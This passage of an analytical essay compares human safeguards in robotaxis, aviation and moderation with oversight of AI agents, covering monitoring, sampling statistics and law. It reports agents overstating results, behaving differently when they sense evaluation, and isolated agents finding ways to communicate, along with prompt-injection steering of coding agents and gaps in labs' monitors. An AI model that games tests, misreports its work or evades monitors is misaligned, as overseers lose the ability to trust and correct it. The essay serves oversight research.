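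| Share trading | Exchanges and brokers | No | Only later, in part | Stocks unaffected by floor closure | No | Too few disasters | Hard at today's speeds |
| YouTube, 2020 | Company, in a pandemic | No | Yes, by accident | Previous quarter | No | Missed harm not measured | Easy once staff returned |
| Meta, 2026 | Company | Yes, figures not public | Partly | Existing system | No | Not public | Slow |
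| TikTok, 2025 | Company | Not public | Not publicly | Previous year | No | Not public | Slow |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Company | Not public | Partly, planted errors | Users on the same commands | Partly | 1,053 planted errors | Very easy |
| Codex, 2026 | Company, as an option | Not public | No | None for users' catches | No | Not public | Very easy |
| Mammography | Researchers, for a trial | Yes | Yes, randomised | Two readers without AI | Yes | 175 interval cancers | Easy while staff remain |
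| Track inspection | Regulator | Yes | Partly, in stages | Earlier defect rate | Partly | Too few derailments | Automatic |

Some ratings are low because severe harm is rare. MASAI's control group had 93 interval cancers among fewer than 53,000 women. At the human benchmark rate, a robotaxi trial would need about 440 million miles in each group to record 93 serious crashes. But Meta and Anthropic handle enough cases to run randomised trials. Meta could keep human review for a random 1% of the posts it hands to AI. Anthropic could have turned on auto mode for a random half of new users and compared how often each group's sessions ended in serious harm.

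A good test also costs money. A company has to keep paying for the safeguard in one group, and a competitor may launch first. If the company publishes its results, the competitor learns from them for free. Uber and Tesla were both working towards public launch targets. Gommers and colleagues report that public and charitable funders paid for MASAI. No company therefore had to bear the cost alone.

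The law also made a large difference. Railroads and airlines needed permission to drop a required safeguard, which gave them a reason to collect evidence. No such rule required Uber to carry a second operator or AI companies to ask users before each action. But a company has less reason to run an expensive test if passing doesn't bring permission, as BNSF found. Regulators can also decide for political reasons. FreightWaves' *Railroads ask federal courts to order FRA to take action* cites unnamed people who say the FRA sometimes ignored its safety experts and rejected or shelved waivers that unions opposed.

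The outcomes of removing safeguards have not closely followed the quality of the evidence for removing them. Waymo's removal of drivers in Phoenix and the airlines' removal of flight engineers both went well, although nobody had a reliable estimate of how many errors those people had been catching.

Better evidence has not always prevented problems. Both engines failed on the Air Transat jet despite fixed thresholds and an independent regulator, and Waymo's excellent record on surface streets did not carry over to freeways.

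It also mattered whether a company could see that a removal was going badly. YouTube saw the problems and brought people back. Uber could have reversed its decision just as easily before the fatal crash, but it wasn't measuring what its lone operators missed.

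## Which lessons hold for AI agents, and which do not?

Uber would have had to watch hours of video to learn how often its lone operators looked away. A company that runs AI agents can measure how well its reviewers work with far less effort. Software logs every action as text, so engineers can replay a decision, try a risky command in a sandbox, or slip a known error into a reviewer's queue. Many of an agent's mistakes, unlike a car crash, are also reversible.

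These advantages make some of the earlier lessons easier to apply. Other lessons depend on conditions that agents often don't meet.

| What helped earlier decisions | Example | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded operating domain | Named streets, speeds and weather | Easy to set for tools and data, hard for tasks |
| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Available for repetitive work, rare for research |
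| Frequent feedback | Touchdown points, engine shutdowns | Fast where automatic tests exist, otherwise slow |
| Caps on exposure | Mileage, order size | Spending, records changed, number of copies running |
| A way back | A driver returns to the seat | Approval prompts return at once, but a sent email stays sent |

### Fences around tools

Favarò and colleagues define the context of a Waymo release by the vehicle and its software, the operating domain, the locations and the number of cars. An engineer can specify a coding agent's access just as exactly, for instance two folders and a test database but no network, but nobody can list everything users will ask the agent to do.

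An agent's reliability varies a lot between tasks that look similar. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for agents doing the company's own research. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). One employee could ask an agent for all three kinds of work using the same files and tools, so limiting its permissions would not restrict it to the work it does well.

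A narrow business agent is more like a robotaxi than a general assistant is. If the agent only matches invoices to purchase orders, its record last month is decent evidence of how it will perform next month. A general assistant built on the same model has no such record for the new kinds of tasks its users give it.

Agents also face more deliberate attacks than cars do. Few drivers set out to fool a robotaxi, but agents constantly read material that strangers have written. According to AI Agent Store (2026), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has demonstrated that outsiders can steer coding agents that run with automatic approval. A low error rate in ordinary work doesn't prevent such attacks, because an attacker who finds the one file in 100,000 that an agent mishandles can send it to every user. Fixed limits on what the agent can reach are therefore a better safeguard against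 attacks than a long clean record.

### Reviewers who can't judge the work

People agree on what counts as a car crash, but it is much harder to judge whether an AI agent chose a poor experiment or wrote code that will cause problems in a year.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares agents with human researchers. It tests whether agents can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's performance gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The comparison is fair but expensive, and it covers only one discovery. Each new trial needs another discovery that the models haven't seen, whereas Waymo gets more evidence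 with every mile its cars drive.

Owen and Bye also warn that agents tend to overstate their results. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may approve a failed experiment, but repeating the experiment loses much of the time the agent saved.

Bainbridge's old objection, that a person cannot check a computer chosen because it decides better than people do, grows stronger as agents improve. It also applies to users who never had the skill to do the work themselves. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Even if they can, checking the work is harder than directing it. Someone who can't read code can see that a booking page works, but probably not that it exposes customers' addresses.

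Supporters of more autonomy reply that people already hold agents back. In its February study, Anthropic concluded that users give models less freedom than the models can handle. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cited an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This estimate is a reason to give agents longer tasks but a poor reason to stop reviewing their work, because half of those tasks would fail and someone would have to identify the failures.

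### Records that expire

*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November 2026. A company that adopted each version on release would have had an average of only twelve days' experience with it before switching to the next.

Replay can make up for part of this. Engineers can give a new model an old request and a fresh copy of the same project, then compare the results. Waymo needed a model of how other drivers would react, but many coding tasks involve nobody else. Replay works less well when the original task depended on a live website or a colleague's replies.

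A replay is also a test, and models may behave differently in tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for.

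Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Stating only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the correct purpose of the test raised success rates substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered them.

Test results that depend on a model's guess about the test's purpose can mislead in either direction, so the models' better behaviour in real use is not necessarily reassuring. Suppose an agent respects restrictions 95% of the time in real work. In tests, it does so 99% of the time when it guesses the purpose correctly and 80% when it does not. If half its guesses are right, it scores 89.5%. A new model that always guesses right scores 99%, so its failures appear to have fallen about tenfold, even if its behaviour in real work has not changed.

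A safety driver's presence did not change how the car's software drove, but an AI agent may behave differently when someone is watching. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do. If reviewers catch half of an agent's errors, removing the reviewers doubles the harm when the agent's error rate stays the same, and quadruples it when the agent makes twice as many errors without review.

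Companies can partly avoid the problem by measuring real work. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between tests and real use. Reviewing a random sample of actions afterwards also helps, because the agent can't tell which ones a person will read. Planted errors remain useful because they test the reviewers, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

### Many copies and uneven undo

Caps on exposure apply well to AI agents. Waymo limits the mileage of new software, and European trading firms must cap a new algorithm's orders in advance. A company can likewise limit how much an agent spends or how many records it changes in a day. Without caps, exposure can grow quickly. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers' coding agents cost up to $23,000 a day to run.

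Caps on agents' actions have to cover all the copies of an agent together. If each of 1,000 copies is allowed to delete ten records, a flaw they share can lead them to delete 10,000. Agents may also influence each other, which Waymo's cars seldom do. METR (2026) investigated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face and found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had worked out a way to communicate.

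Undoing mistakes works well for code but not for payments or leaked passwords, and it can't start until someone notices the mistake. That delay is particularly dangerous in research, where colleagues may build months of work on an agent's false result, and restoring the original file won't repair that work. But if 0.8% of an agent's actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an agent taking 10,000 actions a day would take 80 irreversible ones, few enough for a person to read them all.

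### How laboratories watch their own agents

The companies that build these models also use them to write code and run experiments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes stages that resemble California's permits. OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes during research, then tests them and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. Nuro limits exposure by having employees ride first, but internal use of AI agents isn't necessarily low-risk, because the agents may be working on the code that trains or monitors the next model.

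OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) explains that the company relies mainly on automated monitoring. Probes check a model's internal activity for warning signs, other models review and investigate what the agents did, and people respond to the findings. OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. The audits can show what the monitors miss if auditors include work that no monitor flagged. Outside testers found gaps in internal monitoring at both Anthropic (METR, March 2026) and OpenAI (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026). OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) of its most capable models.

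At Google DeepMind, people still take part in most of the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant overall acceleration of AI research and says that humans remain involved even where agents have taken over parts of it. According to Decrypt (2026), about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure measures how often people were involved, not how many errors they caught, and much of the steering may have been ordinary direction.

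Google DeepMind (2026) has also built a prototype that reviews coding agents' work afterwards and passes suspicious cases to people. The prototype has analysed a million tasks. The company's plan requires stronger detection as models get better at evading it, and stronger prevention as they get better at carrying out attacks. Robotaxi makers usually do the opposite, removing safeguards as their cars become more capable. The difference makes sense because a more skilful car is generally safer, while a more skilful agent can do more damage if it pursues the wrong goal.

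In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait could provide useful evidence if Anthropic decides beforehand which results would extend it and gives the model other work in the meantime, since an idle model would produce no results.

Outsiders have begun to check some of these decisions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating its research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. He welcomes the step but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask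 Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. These terms are better than those for Waymo's internal review, whose targets and results outsiders could not see.

Incident reporting is still weaker for AI agents than in transport. Airlines must track engine shutdowns and robotaxi companies must report crashes, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) is voluntary. The company published six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. They are useful for learning what can go wrong, but the company chose the cases, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

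### Does the law require a person?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule. Article 14 requires developers to design *high-risk* AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

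These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. The closest it comes is for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article covers only high-risk systems. An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk, so decisions like Anthropic's change to Claude Code's default are left to the company. An agent that rejects job applicants would normally be covered.

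Anthropic opposes requiring human approval for every action. According to Blockchain News, it argues that such rules would add friction without making agents safer, and it wants better monitoring after release instead. Its February study could not settle the question because it did not measure how much harm users prevent. The later test, in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, supports the argument much better.

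The best argument for compulsory approval is that it puts a named person in charge and is easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether someone clicked "approve". But a person who approves everything would pass that inspection, and requiring a second reviewer would not help much. If two people each catch 13.6% of errors independently, together they catch about 25%. It seems more promising to require approval only for irreversible actions and to make companies measure how many planted errors their reviewers catch.

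### A staged withdrawal, with numbers

Suppose a company runs agents that take 10,000 actions a day. It will accept at most one error in every 5,000 actions, and its reviewers catch half the errors in the actions they check. It plans to cut the share of actions they check from 100% to 50%, then 10%, then 1%.

At the 10% stage, an agent that errs once in 5,000 actions makes 20 errors in 100,000. About two of them land in the random sample, and the reviewers catch one. The company therefore sees one error per 100,000 actions, a twentieth of the true rate.

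By the rule of three, the company needs an error-free run about three times that long to rule out a higher error rate with 95% confidence. The last column shows the average number of errors that would go uncaught if the agent's error rate were exactly at the limit.

| Share reviewed | Actions per error found | Clean actions needed | Days | Errors missed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 | 3 |
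| 50% | 20,000 | 60,000 | 6 | 9 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 | 57 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 300 | 597 |

Every stage takes 30,000 reviews, or 500 hours at a minute each. Reviewing a smaller share spreads the same work over more days and lets more errors through. So the company should do most of its measuring early and limit what the agent may do in the later stages.

As with robotaxis, requiring a run with no errors would fail most agents that err half as often as the limit. The company could instead allow some errors and watch for a change in the error rate, but that takes longer. Over a million actions at the 10% stage, an agent at the limit would produce about ten known errors. If the company restored full review after 16 known errors, it would wrongly do so for such an agent about 5% of the time and would detect a doubling of the error rate about 84% of the time. That stage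 would last 100 days, and Google would release eight new models in that time at its autumn pace. The company could keep the old model until the stage ended, or go back a stage whenever it switched models.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers keep catching half the errors. If they got bored and caught only a tenth, known errors would fall from one per 100,000 actions to one per 500,000, and the agent would appear to have improved fivefold. The company can guard against this by planting 100 errors at each stage, because a drop from about 50 caught to about 10 would be easy to see.

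Random review is good at finding a flaw that affects many copies at once. If a bad update causes 1,000 errors in a day, a 10% sample will include about 100 of them, and the reviewers will catch about 50. The company can stop the agents that day, although the 1,000 errors will already have happened.

Reviewing a sample of actions would take far too long to reveal rare severe errors. Suppose the agent does something disastrous once in a million actions. If the company reviewed 10% of actions and caught half of the disastrous errors among them, it would find one per 20 million actions, or one every five and a half years, and would miss 19 others in that time. Google DeepMind argues in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that developers cannot wait to observe severe risks in the real world before deciding how to deal with them.

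The company would do better to have people review the actions that are hard to undo. If these make up 1% of actions and account for 90% of severe errors, reviewing all of them would take 100 reviews a day instead of 1,000. Reviewers who still catch half the errors they see would then stop 45% of severe errors instead of 5%, provided they review each action before it runs. More than half of severe errors would still get through, so the company would also need hard limits on the worst actions and backup copies that the agent cannot reach.
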